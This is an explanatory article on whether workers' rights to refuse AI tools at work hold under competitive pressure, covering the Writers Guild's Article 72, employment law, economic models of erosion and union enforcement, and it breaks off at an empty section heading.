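# Individual rights to opt out of AI at work, and how well they hold under competitive pressure

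## What a right to opt out of AI is, and who has one

An opt-out right is an individual worker's enforceable entitlement to refuse to use a tool without punishment from their employer. Few workers have one for artificial intelligence. Most people who can avoid AI tools at work can do so only because their employer has not yet made them mandatory, which is a much weaker position. Workers who refuse must also keep earning a living alongside colleagues who use AI and in competition with firms that do. Whether a right to refuse can last under those conditions depends partly on law and partly on economics.

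A clear example is the contract that the Writers Guild of America (2023), the union of American film and television writers, signed with the Hollywood studios after a strike. Paragraph E of its article on generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that learn patterns from data and produce text or other content, bars companies from requiring writers, as a condition of employment, to use such a program to write script material. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) left that paragraph unchanged, and it now runs to May 1, 2030.

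The clause lets writers refuse only AI that generates written material, so a studio may still require them to use other AI, such as a plagiarism detector. The studio may also assign a writer to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay, provided it discloses where the text came from and pays the writer as the first author. The article gives writers no right to refuse such work. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent. The words "condition of employment" also do not clearly cover a producer who hires a faster writer next time.

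### Arrangements that people confuse with an opt-out right

A voluntary policy is an employer's statement that using a tool is optional, and the employer can withdraw it at will. The University of Kentucky had something like this in 2026, when it encouraged staff to use AI in their work but did not require it. David Durman, a research administrator there, still asked for a religious exemption because he feared that use could eventually become mandatory, Mollman (2026) reports in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* The university granted his request in September. Durman had already been free to decline, so the exemption may not have changed his daily work, but it gave him a claim that would still hold if the policy changed.

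A collective veto is a union's contractual power to stop an employer from introducing a machine or method. The union at the news outlet Politico had something close to one. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that management brought in inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, the union forced the dispute into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. The power belongs to the union, so any reporter who liked the tools lost them too, and one who objected to them would have had no separate claim if the union had agreed to keep them. Many contracts stop short of a veto. At the video game company ZeniMax, management must notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools, but it does not have to get the union's agreement.

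Workers can also bargain for something in return for accepting a new technology. A buyout gives them money or security, while a job guarantee promises that named workers will keep their employment or pay after a machine has taken over their work. The closest equivalent to a job guarantee in current AI bargaining is the work-preservation clause. The law professor Anne Lofaso, in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026), expects unions to seek more of these clauses, which typically require management to train existing workers on the new technology or to keep skilled labor on. A job guarantee protects workers' income but leaves the employer free to change the work, so workers may be very secure and still have no right to refuse anything.

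These arrangements differ in whether they let an individual worker refuse AI, let workers refuse it collectively, or set what workers get if they don't refuse. They are easy to confuse because all of them get reported as "AI protections". Evidence that one of them lasted is only indirect evidence about the others.

### The legal default

A worker in the United States who has none of these arrangements has little legal protection. Most American employment is "at will", meaning that either side can end it at any time for any lawful reason, and the law does not forbid firing someone for disliking certain software. An advice column that minoanmiss reposted told a senior manager with ethical objections to AI that an employer can lawfully order its staff to use AI and fire those who refuse. An advice column is weak authority, but this advice matches the general doctrine, and employers have acted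 accordingly. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fired engineers who did not follow its chief executive's instruction to start using AI. That instruction was a usage mandate, an employer's rule that staff must use AI, often with a measured minimum.

The default varies by country. In HRD's *Legal risks of firing employees who refuse to adopt AI tools*, the Canadian employment lawyer Michelle McKinnon warns employers in Canada against copying Coinbase, because dismissal law is much stricter there than in the US. The stricter law makes it more expensive to fire an employee who refuses to use AI, but it doesn't give employees a right to refuse.

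A union contract gives American workers somewhat more say than they have by default, even when it gives them no veto. Companies have been bargaining for clauses that reserve decisions about technology to management. Adam Forman, a lawyer at Epstein Becker & Green, told Bloomberg Government that employers with such clauses still have to notify the union and discuss the effects on the workforce.

European law gives more weight to that kind of discussion. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, cites three articles of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on information and consultation of workers, collective bargaining, and fair working conditions. He reads them as a basis for asking whether a new system is management's decision alone or a negotiated change. He also notes that the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they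 apply EU law, so an employee cannot turn every private business decision into a Charter claim. Some national laws go further. In Germany a works council, the elected body that represents a firm's employees, has a say over the introduction of technical equipment that monitors staff, and a conciliation panel decides if the two sides cannot agree. But employees hold these rights as a group, and they are mostly rights to be informed and consulted. A German clerk whose works council has approved an AI system is not much better placed to refuse it than a clerk in Ohio, though she would be harder to dismiss.

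### Where a right can come from

A worker's freedom to decline AI can come from a contract, a statute or an employer's policy. A policy is the weakest of these, and it creates a right in the strict sense only if something enforceable backs it.

Contracts can be the most specific source of a right to opt out. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) says that regulation can set minimum rights and collective bargaining can turn them into enforceable rules for a particular occupation or workplace. But only 11.2% of US workers, or about 16.5 million people, had union representation in 2025, according to Axios. The figure is about 36% in education, training and library work, 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. However, the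 provisions that Axios describes, in journalism and elsewhere, cover matters such as notice, bargaining, and consent to digital replicas of actors, and none gives an individual the right to decline a tool. The share of American workers with a contractual opt-out must therefore be well below 11.2%, and it is probably tiny in software, where Coinbase's engineers lost their jobs.

Statutes apply even to workers without a union. Some are older laws not written for AI. Durman's exemption, for example, rests on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which requires employers to accommodate religious belief within limits. California's more recent efforts to legislate specifically on AI show how hard it is to turn a principle into a legal protection. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill about clinicians and AI and vetoed another.

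Newsom signed AB 1979, which concerns clinical decision support systems, software that advises on a patient's care. Under the bill, health facilities must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when such a system informs their work, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). He vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers who exercised that judgment. An earlier version would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding the system's output, or for relying on it, according to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would end up ruling on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise, as Azra Bihorac recounts in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the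 law* (2026). Bihorac observes that naming the clinician as the decision-maker does not settle what happens when deciding means resisting a system that the hospital has bought and wants everyone to use.

A U.S. Senate bill on the same subject, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US SB2997* lists no action since.

Even if all of these had passed, they would have created a right to override AI, which is slightly different from a right to opt out of it. A right to override protects a nurse who disagrees with the software's recommendation, but she must still receive the recommendation and may have to work with the software all day.

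### Competitive pressure at three levels

Even if a worker has a real right to opt out and the employer respects it, competitive pressure remains. This is the loss that workers who refuse AI, or the firms that employ them, suffer because others use it, and it can occur without anyone breaking a rule.

Competitive pressure to use AI starts between workers. Visual artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) tried to abstain from generative AI as a form of resistance. Their employers and clients held varied views of it, but artists who disagreed with them felt more pressure to use it, and some had to use it against their wishes. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), who were discussing AI stand-ins for managers, expected that workers who refused would be replaced by more willing ones. One participant made an exception for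 industries where talent is scarce. The stand-ins were hypothetical, so these expectations show what workers fear more than what employers do. The exception is still plausible, because a worker whom the firm cannot easily replace has bargaining power that a contract clause does not provide.

Firms also compete with each other. Suppose a translation agency has 40 translators, and AI doubles what each can produce in a day at equal quality and almost no cost. If ten decline to use it, the agency produces 70 units of work for the same wages as a rival that produces 80 because all its translators use AI. The agency's labor cost per page is therefore about 14% higher. More generally, if a share r of the staff refuses and the tool multiplies each user's output by s, the firm's unit labor cost is s / (s − r(s − 1)) times its rival's.

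Under this formula, if a quarter of the staff refuse to use the tool, the firm's disadvantage can never exceed a third, however fast the tool becomes, because the other three quarters still use it. An individual refuser's disadvantage has no such limit, because her output relative to a colleague's is 1/s, which keeps shrinking as the tool improves. A firm might therefore tolerate a few refusers for a long time while their own position kept getting worse. The model is crude. It assumes that clients see no difference in quality, and if some will pay extra for unassisted work, the pressure could vanish or even reverse.

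One remedy for competitive pressure between firms is to bind them all to the same rule. The Writers Guild agreement does this in part, since it covers the major studios and networks together and no signatory can undercut another by requiring its writers to use AI. But such a rule may do nothing about competition from outside the group, such as from another port, region or medium. Cargo can go to a different coast if every employer on one coast keeps the older way of unloading ships. Similarly, if every studio respects its writers' refusals to use AI, viewers can drift to online video that no Guild contract covers.

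### Four tests of stability

"Does the right last?" is too vague to check against a record. It helps to break it into four tests:

1. The text survives renewal. When the contract expires or legislators reopen the statute, the right comes through intact.
2. Refusers escape loss. Those who decline keep the pay, hours, promotions and chances of rehire that similar colleagues have.
3. The older method stays workable. A refuser can still get the materials, equipment, training and cooperation that the work requires without the new tool.
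4. People use the right. Some workers actually decline, and some are still declining years later.

A right can pass the first test and fail the rest. Suppose the translation agency's staff have a union contract that bars the agency from disciplining translators for declining AI. The union renews the clause twice, unchanged. Meanwhile, the agency introduces an output quota, the amount of work a worker must produce to keep a job or a pay level. The quota for the top pay grade is 4,000 words a day. Translators produce 5,000 with AI and 2,500 without it, so everyone who declines AI drops a grade. Management says, perhaps sincerely, that this isn't a punishment because the quota is the same for everyone. Then the agency stops paying for its old terminology database and moves the editors who checked human drafts to checking machine output. A translator who wants to work without AI now has no reference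 tools and nobody to read her drafts. Ten people declined AI in the first year, but nobody does in the sixth, even though the clause is still in the contract.

The first test is the easiest to apply, since it takes only a copy of each agreement, but we probably learn the least from it. The fourth needs some care, because people might not use a right either because refusing now puts them at too great a disadvantage or because they no longer want to refuse. Low use counts against a right only where there is some sign that people wanted to decline and felt they could not.

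### What the historical cases were

AI at work is too recent to have a long record, so much of the evidence has to come from older technologies. None of the three main cases involved a purely individual right to refuse a machine. In one, American newspaper printers had a collective veto over automated typesetting, which their union later gave up in exchange for job guarantees. In another, Pacific coast dockworkers agreed to new cargo-handling methods in return for money and security before containers had taken over most of the work. Both cases can show what a union can get in exchange for its consent and how that changes as rivals adopt the technology. They can show much less about a worker who refuses alone, because the union held the power to refuse.

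Doctors who declined electronic health records come closer in that respect. The American program was legally optional, but the federal government paid practices that adopted the records and later cut Medicare payments to those that did not. The comparison is weaker on employment, because a doctor who owned the practice had no boss to forbid paper charts, and the penalty came from the government as payer. The case therefore bears mainly on the second test, what a person loses by refusing when refusal is lawful, and the third, how long the old method remains practical once most others have left it.

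## The view that individual opt-outs erode

The argument against individual opt-out rights is that they leave the choice to each worker, but under competitive pressure, how much a worker loses by refusing AI depends on what everyone else chooses. As more workers adopt AI, most of those who would have preferred to refuse eventually give in, each for sensible reasons, and the right still exists but goes unused.

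Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in 1998 that people would similarly give up their privacy voluntarily, "making the legal protection of privacy futile", a line that Peppet (2011) uses as the epigraph to *Unraveling Privacy*. Economists and lawyers have worked out several ways this could happen, mostly with farmers, law firms, salesmen and doctors in mind. Each depends on different conditions, so a workplace may face all of these pressures or hardly any.

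### The rat race

Employers often cannot observe what they most want to know about a worker, so they may guess it from an indicator, a trait that is easy to observe. In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, Akerlof (1976) argued that indicators distort an economy, compared with one in which everybody has full information. In his rat-race example, the indicator is the speed of the assembly line a worker chooses. Suppose able workers mind a fast line less than others do. The fast line then attracts abler people, and an employer can pay more on it. A worker who picks a comfortable speed ends up beside less able people and earns what they earn. To avoid that, workers join faster lines than they would choose if employers could observe ability directly.

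Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, applied this to large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each gains when the others work hard, and they want to promote junior lawyers (associates) who will keep working hard afterwards. They cannot observe who will do so, so they look at the hours associates bill to clients. Associates who would rather work less therefore bill long hours too, and all associates work more than is efficient. Data from two large firms supported this account.

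A firm cannot easily cut hours on its own, because shorter hours appeal most to the lawyers least inclined to work. Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007) reports an unscientific ABA Journal survey in which 84.2% of 2,377 respondents said they would earn less in return for lower hour requirements. But in ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, a manager whose firm required 2,000 billable hours a year said that lowering the requirement for all associates would not work, because most of his recruits wanted top pay and engaging work. He preferred to offer a choice of hours and pay. His view of his recruits may be more accurate than the survey, because respondents could say they would take a pay cut without having to take one. Or his recruits may be telling him what an ambitious person says to a manager, which is roughly what the rat-race model predicts.

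The same argument applies to AI, with use of the tool in place of hours. A manager who wants adaptable, ambitious staff cannot see ambition directly but can see who uses AI, so she judges ambition by use. Workers who dislike the tool then use it anyway, to avoid looking unable to cope with it. An opt-out right would stop the manager from firing a worker who refuses, but it would do much less for that worker when a promotion goes to someone else, since the worker would have to prove that the refusal was the reason.

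*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) offers a rival explanation for long hours, treating the early years at a law firm as an audition for partnership. At first nobody, including the associate, knows whether an associate has a partner's talents. Firms identify more future partners when they give associates more tasks, which can justify heavy workloads. In the paper's data, lawyers with roughly ten years' experience who left private law or the partnership track cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rose, as one would expect once the audition was over. Under this account, an associate who refused to use AI would still do badly, because the firm would learn more about colleagues who got through more cases. But the pressure should fall mainly on junior staff and ease once the firm has judged their abilities.

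Barlevy and Neal also describe a model by the economist Bengt Holmström in which young workers put in extra effort to raise the output by which employers judge their ability. Employers expect this and allow for it, so the extra effort doesn't make workers seem more able than they are. But if one worker stopped, employers would mistake normal effort for low ability. The model seems to fit AI use well in jobs where the manager sees only the finished work. Once she assumes that everyone's reports had AI help, an unaided report looks like the work of a slow writer.

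### An illustration: a quota that moves with the average

In a hypothetical workplace, a worker who refuses AI makes 100 units a week, and a colleague who uses it makes 130. The employer sets the weekly quota at 90% of the staff average. If nobody uses AI, the quota is 90 and the refuser meets it. If a share *a* of the staff uses AI, the average is 100 + 30*a* and the quota is 90 + 27*a*. The quota exceeds 100 when *a* is above 10/27, so the refuser misses it once more than about 37% of the staff use AI, even though her own output hasn't changed.

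More generally, if AI raises output by a fraction *g*, she misses the quota when *a* × *g* is greater than 1/9.

| Output gain from AI | Share of AI users above which a refuser misses the quota | Her shortfall if all her colleagues use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | none |
| 20% | 56% | 7% |
| 30% | 37% | 15% |
| 50% | 22% | 26% |
| 100% | 11% | 44% |

If AI raises output by less than about 11%, a worker who opts out never misses the quota, even when everyone else uses AI. If AI doubles output, adoption by 11% of the staff is enough to make her miss it.

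The model treats refusers as identical, so they all miss the quota at the same moment, but real refusers would work at different speeds. In an otherwise identical office, someone who makes 95 units unaided would miss the quota once about 19% of colleagues use AI, while someone who makes 115 could meet it until about 93% do. If the slower refusers then take up AI, they raise the average, and with it the quota for everyone still refusing. A modest uptake can therefore lead to a much larger one. The last people refusing would tend to be those who were unusually fast without AI.

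All of this depends on the employer recalculating the average. If the quota stayed at 90, the refuser would have nothing to worry about.

### The treadmill

Self-employed people and whole firms can face similar pressure without an employer setting a quota. In 1958, the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described how this happens in farming and called it a treadmill. According to the international farming assessment on the website Weltagrarbericht, farmers who adopt a cheaper or more productive technology early make a windfall profit because they still sell at the old price. When others follow, total production rises and the price starts to fall. The early adopters lose their windfall, and much of the gain goes to buyers. Farmers who have not adopted now sell at the new price while paying the old costs, so they have to adopt to get back to roughly where they were, or leave farming.

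An opt-out right doesn't protect a farmer from falling prices, because it is a claim against an employer, and no one is obliged to keep paying the farmer last year's price. It also doesn't protect a freelance illustrator whose competitors begin to charge half as much.

A treadmill can also remove people who never refused a technology. Black farmers fell from 14% of all US farm operators in 1920 to 4% in 1969. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) uses Cochrane's theory to study this decline and links it to racial discrimination in policy on land, education and financial assistance. Because discrimination is such a large part of this history, we cannot use these figures to estimate how fast a treadmill removes people who simply decline a technology. But farmers who refuse a technology have to sell at the same price as those who cannot afford it.

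The competitive pressure on a firm that lets its staff refuse AI depends on how many refuse and how much of its cost is labor. The translation agency's disadvantage was in labor cost alone, and most firms have other costs, so the same disadvantage is a smaller share of their total. In a simple example, a product costs 100 to make, of which 40 is labor, AI is free, and staff who use it produce 30% more, as in the quota example. If all of a rival's staff use AI, its labor cost falls to 40/1.3, or 30.8, and its total cost to 90.8. A firm where 10% of the staff refuse has a total cost of 91.5, only 0.8% more than its rival. A firm where everyone refuses still has a cost of 100, so if competition drives the price down close to 90.8, it loses about 9 on every unit and probably closes.

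When few workers use a right to opt out of AI, honoring it costs a firm little. This counts against the simplest version of the erosion argument, in which competition forces firms to get rid of every worker who opts out. A worker who loses her job after opting out is more likely to lose it because of how her employer sets quotas than because the firm could not survive while employing her.

The cost could still matter where margins are thin. If the rival earns 2% on its sales, the firm with 10% refusers would lose more than a third of the profit it could have made if it matched the rival's price. Its share of refusers might also rise, because a firm known for honoring refusals would attract refusers from elsewhere, just as an offer of short hours attracts lawyers who want to work less. At 30% its cost would be 93.1, about 2.5% above the rival's. A law that bound every firm would remove the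 worry about a rising share, because refusers would have no reason to gather in one place.

Small firms may be less able to let staff opt out. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) cites research suggesting that smaller news organizations may adopt AI to survive, even when this means giving up some editorial control. An editor who is already giving up some control would probably find it hard to let half the newsroom decline to use AI.

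### How optional disclosure unravels

Refusing can also put people at a disadvantage because of what others infer from it. In the standard example, a buyer knows that a crate holds at most 100 oranges but cannot open it before the sale. The seller may state the number or stay silent, but faces stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, since buyers pay less when they don't know. Buyers can then work out that a silent seller has at most 99, so the seller with 99 also speaks up. This continues down to the seller with a single orange. Sanford Grossman, writing about warranties, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, arrived at this logic independently.

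Peppet applied this reasoning to personal data. The insurer Progressive offered discounts of up to 25% to drivers who let it monitor their driving. At first only good drivers have a reason to accept. But as more of them do, an insurer can assume that anyone who refuses drives badly, and the discount for volunteers becomes a penalty for everyone else. An executive at a company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León said, "When you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help." He added that opting out would make a person more conspicuous than taking part.

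A worker might prefer to keep private how well she works with AI, or whether she is willing to use it at all. A legislature could forbid employers to ask. Peppet explains why such bans rarely work, using an example from the economist Robert Frank. If employers may not ask applicants whether they are married or plan to have children, those whose answers employers would like best will volunteer them, and employers will assume the worst about the rest. Similarly, applicants who are good with AI will say so on their résumés, and employers may take silence for incompetence or stubbornness. To prevent this, the law would have to stop people from advertising a skill, which is hard to imagine.

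This mechanism can work even if AI isn't useful, as long as employers believe that good workers use it. In the quota example, by contrast, the refuser was safe if AI added less than 11% to output. Employers also need some way to check workers' skill with AI, because if anyone could claim to be an expert user without consequence, employers would learn nothing from the claim. A log of each employee's AI use would be a partial check, though it measures how much people use the tool and not how well.

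### When the law comes to expect the machine

Roughly, a doctor is negligent if she takes less care than a competent doctor would have taken in her place, a level lawyers call the standard of care. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once machine-learning systems prove better than doctors at diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require their use.

Suppose a doctor lawfully declines to use such a system and misses a tumor. The patient sues, with evidence that the system would very probably have found it, and other doctors testify that they use it routinely. The doctor's opt-out right is no defense, because it is a right against the hospital and the patient never agreed to it. The doctor's insurer can foresee such cases and may raise her premium or refuse to cover her, even if nobody ever sues. A rule that protects clinicians' independent judgment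 from their employers, such as the one in California's AB 1979, would not by itself protect them from lawsuits by patients.

Froomkin and colleagues recommend changing the liability rules to make meaningful participation by physicians part of the standard of care, so that machines do not end up diagnosing alone. Their proposal would keep a doctor involved alongside the machine, but it would not protect a doctor who wants to opt out of using one.

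The argument is a forecast, and it depends on the machine being demonstrably better. Until that is clear, liability may instead discourage doctors from relying on AI, since they can also be sued for following a bad recommendation. Most occupations have nothing like malpractice law, so a copywriter, for example, doesn't face lawsuits for not using AI.

### When the older method disappears

People who refuse a technology usually depend on others who still work in the old way. Froomkin and colleagues discuss what would happen if hospitals tried to replace a specialty such as radiology with machine learning. Radiologists' salaries might drop at first, which would slow the change by making them cheaper to keep. Later, demand for them could shrink to almost nothing, and students who care about salary would avoid the specialty. Patients who wanted a scan read without AI might then find nobody able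 to do it, and young doctors might find nobody to teach them the skill.

The problem is more general, because much of what unaided work requires has a fixed cost. Suppose the translation agency's terminology database costs $20,000 a year however many people use it. That comes to $500 per translator if 40 work without AI, and $10,000 if only two do. The cost per refuser therefore rises as fewer people refuse.

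This complicates the finding that a rarely used right is cheap to honor. The finding probably holds for a copywriter, who needs little that her AI-using colleagues do not also need, but less well for anyone who relies on special equipment, suppliers or trained colleagues that nobody else needs any more.

### The argument applied to AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labor and participation. If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute, firms and governments that keep relying on people will be outcompeted by those that don't, and humans could gradually lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. One person's refusal to use AI would have very little effect on this process. But their argument concerns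 AI that replaces people, which is a stronger assumption than AI that makes them faster. A right to do a job without AI gives very little protection if the employer no longer needs anyone to do that job.

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews from late 2025 with 22 recruiters working in the United States, who reasoned similarly about their own work. Some mentioned colleagues who closed cases faster, and others mentioned company goals for AI use. One said of firms in general, "if you're not using it, you're gonna die."

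They also described an arms race that none of the older models quite covers. Job seekers use AI to send out more applications, with résumés that closely match the job description, and recruiters use AI to filter them. A recruiter who declines to use AI now has to read many more applications that are harder to tell apart. This makes refusing more difficult, even though neither her employer nor her colleagues have done anything to cause it. But the participants reported only marginal gains in efficiency, so people may feel strong pressure to adopt a tool that helps them only a little. The study included only people who had used generative AI in hiring, so it provides no evidence of how recruiters who refused fared.

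### Where the mechanisms fail

When AI adds little to output, workers who refuse to use it can still keep up with a rising quota. If the marginal gains that the recruiters reported are typical of their trade, a recruiter who refused might meet a quota like the one in the example indefinitely. But this lasts only while the tools stay mediocre at the task. A worker who can safely refuse when AI adds 8% could be in trouble two years later, even if her contract and her employer's rules haven't changed.

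The rat race occurs only when a reward goes to whoever ranks highest. A teacher whose salary depends only on years of service loses no pay when a colleague prepares lessons twice as fast. She might still lose her job if the school later decides layoffs by comparing teachers' work, so her protection also depends on the rules for promotion and layoffs.

The treadmill argument assumes that buyers do not care how a product was made, which is nearly true of maize but much less true of portraits. In the example, a firm whose workers all refuse AI would have to charge about 10% more than its rival to cover its higher costs. It would also need a way to prove that its work is human. If it could prove this, and buyers wanted human work, unraveling would run in the other direction. Makers who did not use AI would say so, and buyers would assume that everyone else used it. How many buyers would pay the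 extra 10% is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies by trade.

Unraveling can also stop partway if observers cannot tell what silence means. Peppet describes a study of roughly 3,000 applicants to American colleges where disclosing scores on the SAT, an entrance exam, was optional. Applicants with the highest scores disclosed them, but Black and female applicants were more likely than others to withhold reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that many of them considered the test unfair. Similarly, if enough capable workers refuse AI on principle, an employer learns little about anyone's ability from a refusal. But Peppet doubts that norms against disclosure usually survive when the hidden information is worth money. An employer may also care about the refusal itself, whatever the worker's ability.

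Employers can also set a separate quota for people who refuse AI. At 90% of the unaided average, the quota would be 90 in the example, and the refuser would always meet it. The law firm Lathrop GPM did something comparable with hours, letting associates choose to bill either 1,600 or 1,900 a year, according to BenefitsPRO (2023). Those who chose 1,600 earned less but, the firm's managing partner said, had the same opportunities for partnership and professional development. An employer who paid strictly by output would likewise pay the refuser about 77% of what her colleagues get, so with a separate quota she may keep her job but still earn less than they do. The quota also becomes harder to calculate as fewer people refuse. When only one is left, the unaided average is just her own output, and she and the employer would have to agree on a fixed number instead.

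## The view that opt-outs hold when a union enforces them

Unions, and researchers who support them, think a right to refuse AI can last if an organization polices it for workers and can force the employer to comply. A union does this by striking or by going to arbitration, in which a neutral outsider hears a dispute and gives a binding decision. This view is a reply to the erosion argument, which is mostly about a worker who faces her employer and her competitors alone.

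*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* makes the general case that the labor market already favors employers, that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them turn this knowledge into protections. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote the paper with a research group of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, and two other organizations. *It's in Your Contract*, from the Communications Workers of America, adds that a contract binds an employer because the union can "grieve, arbitrate, and enforce". To grieve is to complain formally that the employer has broken the contract.

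Suppose a translator at the agency from the earlier examples declines AI, as her contract allows, and loses a pay grade. On her own, she would have to hire a lawyer and show that her refusal was the reason. A union can file the grievance for her, pay for the case, and point to five other translators who lost a grade in the same month. It can also bargain over the quota, which in those examples harmed refusers more than any threat of dismissal did. If the union bargains with many agencies at once, it can set a minimum rate per page for all of them.

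### What the Writers Guild's article does about pay

The best test of this view is Article 72 of the Writers Guild's agreement with the Hollywood studios, because it gives individual writers the right to decline to use AI for script material and is backed by a union with a record of striking. The paragraph granting that right is only two sentences long. Much more of the article covers pay and credit when AI-generated text enters a project anyway.

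In their 2023 agreement, the studios and the Writers Guild of America settled that unpublished AI text counts as neither assigned material nor source material, and that a writer cannot lose separated rights because of it. Assigned material is whatever a company gives a writer to work from, and it can lower the fee because part of the work already exists. Source material is an earlier work, such as a novel, that affects who gets which credit. Separated rights are rights the original writer keeps after selling a script, such as a claim to payment for sequels. One writer explained in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* that a studio can't treat AI text like a book it wants someone to adapt, because AI text doesn't stand on its own.

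Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a new screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite (invented figures). Without Article 72, a studio could generate a first draft with AI for almost nothing and pay a writer $40,000 to rewrite it, saving $60,000. Under the article, the studio must pay that writer the full $100,000, plus an extra amount that the agreement sets for screenplays with no assigned material, so the AI draft saves nothing on the minimum fee. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's script, it pays the $40,000 rewrite fee, because by then a person has written a screenplay.

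The same is true in television, where a company that gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks for a script based on it must pay for both the story and the script.

Credit also affects residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses their work. Until 2026, a television writer whose episode was based on source material received about two-thirds of the usual fixed residual, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. If AI text had counted as source material, a studio could have cut a writer's residual by about a third by generating an outline first. The 2026 agreement gives these writers the full fixed residual if nobody else has a story credit. The rule that AI text is not source material therefore protects less money in television than it did in 2023, though credit still depends on it.

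### Why the pay rules may matter more than the right to refuse

The right to refuse helps only writers who use it, and a freelancer who does risks not being hired again. The pay rules cover any writer the studio hires, including one who likes AI, without anyone having to object. They also remove much of the studio's financial reason to give writers an AI draft.

They also soften competition between writers. Unlike a farmer on the treadmill, a writer under the Guild agreement cannot undercut others by working for less than the minimum, and the article treats a script she writes with AI, with the company's consent, as ordinary literary material. Suppose a draft takes a refuser 12 weeks and an AI user 6. Both earn the same fee. The refuser falls behind only if the AI user can fill the other six weeks with paid work. That may be difficult at the moment, since the WGA says in its summary of the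 2026 deal that the industry's contraction has reduced the number of jobs. But when jobs are scarce, a producer has more writers to choose from, and a producer in a hurry may choose the faster one.

The pay rules have gaps too. They guarantee only minimum fees, so a company could offer a writer who normally earns three times the minimum much less to work from an AI draft without breaching the article. They also apply only to AI text that the company has not already published or exploited. A studio could in theory release an AI-generated story as an e-book and then treat it as a book to adapt. The companies promised not to publish AI text as a way to evade the rules, but the Guild would have to prove that this was their purpose.

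Article 72 has a larger gap. It stops a studio from paying a writer less because AI did some of the work, but it does not oblige the studio to hire a writer at all. If AI could produce scripts that were ready to film, a studio that had to pay a writer the full fee for any involvement would have a reason to hire none. The agreement's staffing rules offer some protection in television. From 2027, more streaming and pay-TV series must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, the writer in charge of the series. The rules require those jobs however quickly the writers work, so they are perhaps the closest thing in the agreement to a defense against replacement.

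If studios have held back from AI scripts so far, copyright may also be part of the reason. Article 72 lets a company reject any use of AI that could weaken its copyright in a script, and studios want to own what they film. We therefore can't tell how much of any restraint is due to the Guild. A court decision or statute that made copyright in AI-assisted scripts more secure would be a harder test of the clause than anything since 2023.

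### Choosing AI under a deadline

The WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, restates that a writer may use AI if she wants to and the company agrees. But the company's own actions can make her want to. A producer who asks for a draft in three weeks when it would normally take ten doesn't break any rule in Article 72. If the writer then asks for permission to use AI, that counts as her choice under the contract.

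Writers feel this pressure more strongly when they have more to lose with a job, and losing a job will soon put their health insurance at greater risk. A writer now qualifies for the Guild's health plan by earning $46,759 in a year, the minimum fee for writing one hour-long episode for prime-time network television. From July 2027 the threshold will be 110% of that fee, or $53,773, so one episode at the minimum rate will no longer be enough. A writer who loses a single assignment to a faster colleague could therefore lose her coverage too, although writers can use credits from earlier years to extend it.

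A studio's power to refuse a writer's request to use AI is a partial check. But the studio holds that power for its own benefit, so the power would not help reluctant writers if studios came to prefer scripts written with AI.

### What is known about compliance

There is little public evidence on whether studios follow the clause. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page for members updated on November 13, 2026, lists court filings, letters to studio heads and lobbying on several bills, but no grievance or arbitration ruling under Article 72. The Guild asks writers to contact it if a company has asked them to use AI or given them AI-generated material, and it has set up a committee to hear about their experiences.

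Three years without a public dispute could mean studios comply. The writer who spoke to LAist in 2023 said every writer he knew loathed AI, so studios may have seen little point in pushing it on them. It could also mean that writers have not reported breaches, or that the Guild has settled them privately. A freelancer who suspects she lost a job because she wouldn't use AI has no dismissal to complain about and will rarely know why the producer chose someone else.

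The Guild's advice about pitch meetings shows how much still depends on the individual. Producers sometimes ask writers to consent to AI transcription of a pitch on a video call. The Guild tells writers to refuse, because a transcript amounts to free written work. But a writer has to refuse on her own, while pitching to the person she is trying to impress, and the Guild can back her up only afterwards.

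The clause has passed the first of the four tests of stability, since its text survived a renewal. It probably passes the third for now, because writing a script without AI doesn't require special equipment or many colleagues who also work that way. There is no good evidence on whether writers who refuse to use AI lose out by doing so, or on how many refuse.

### The 2026 renewal

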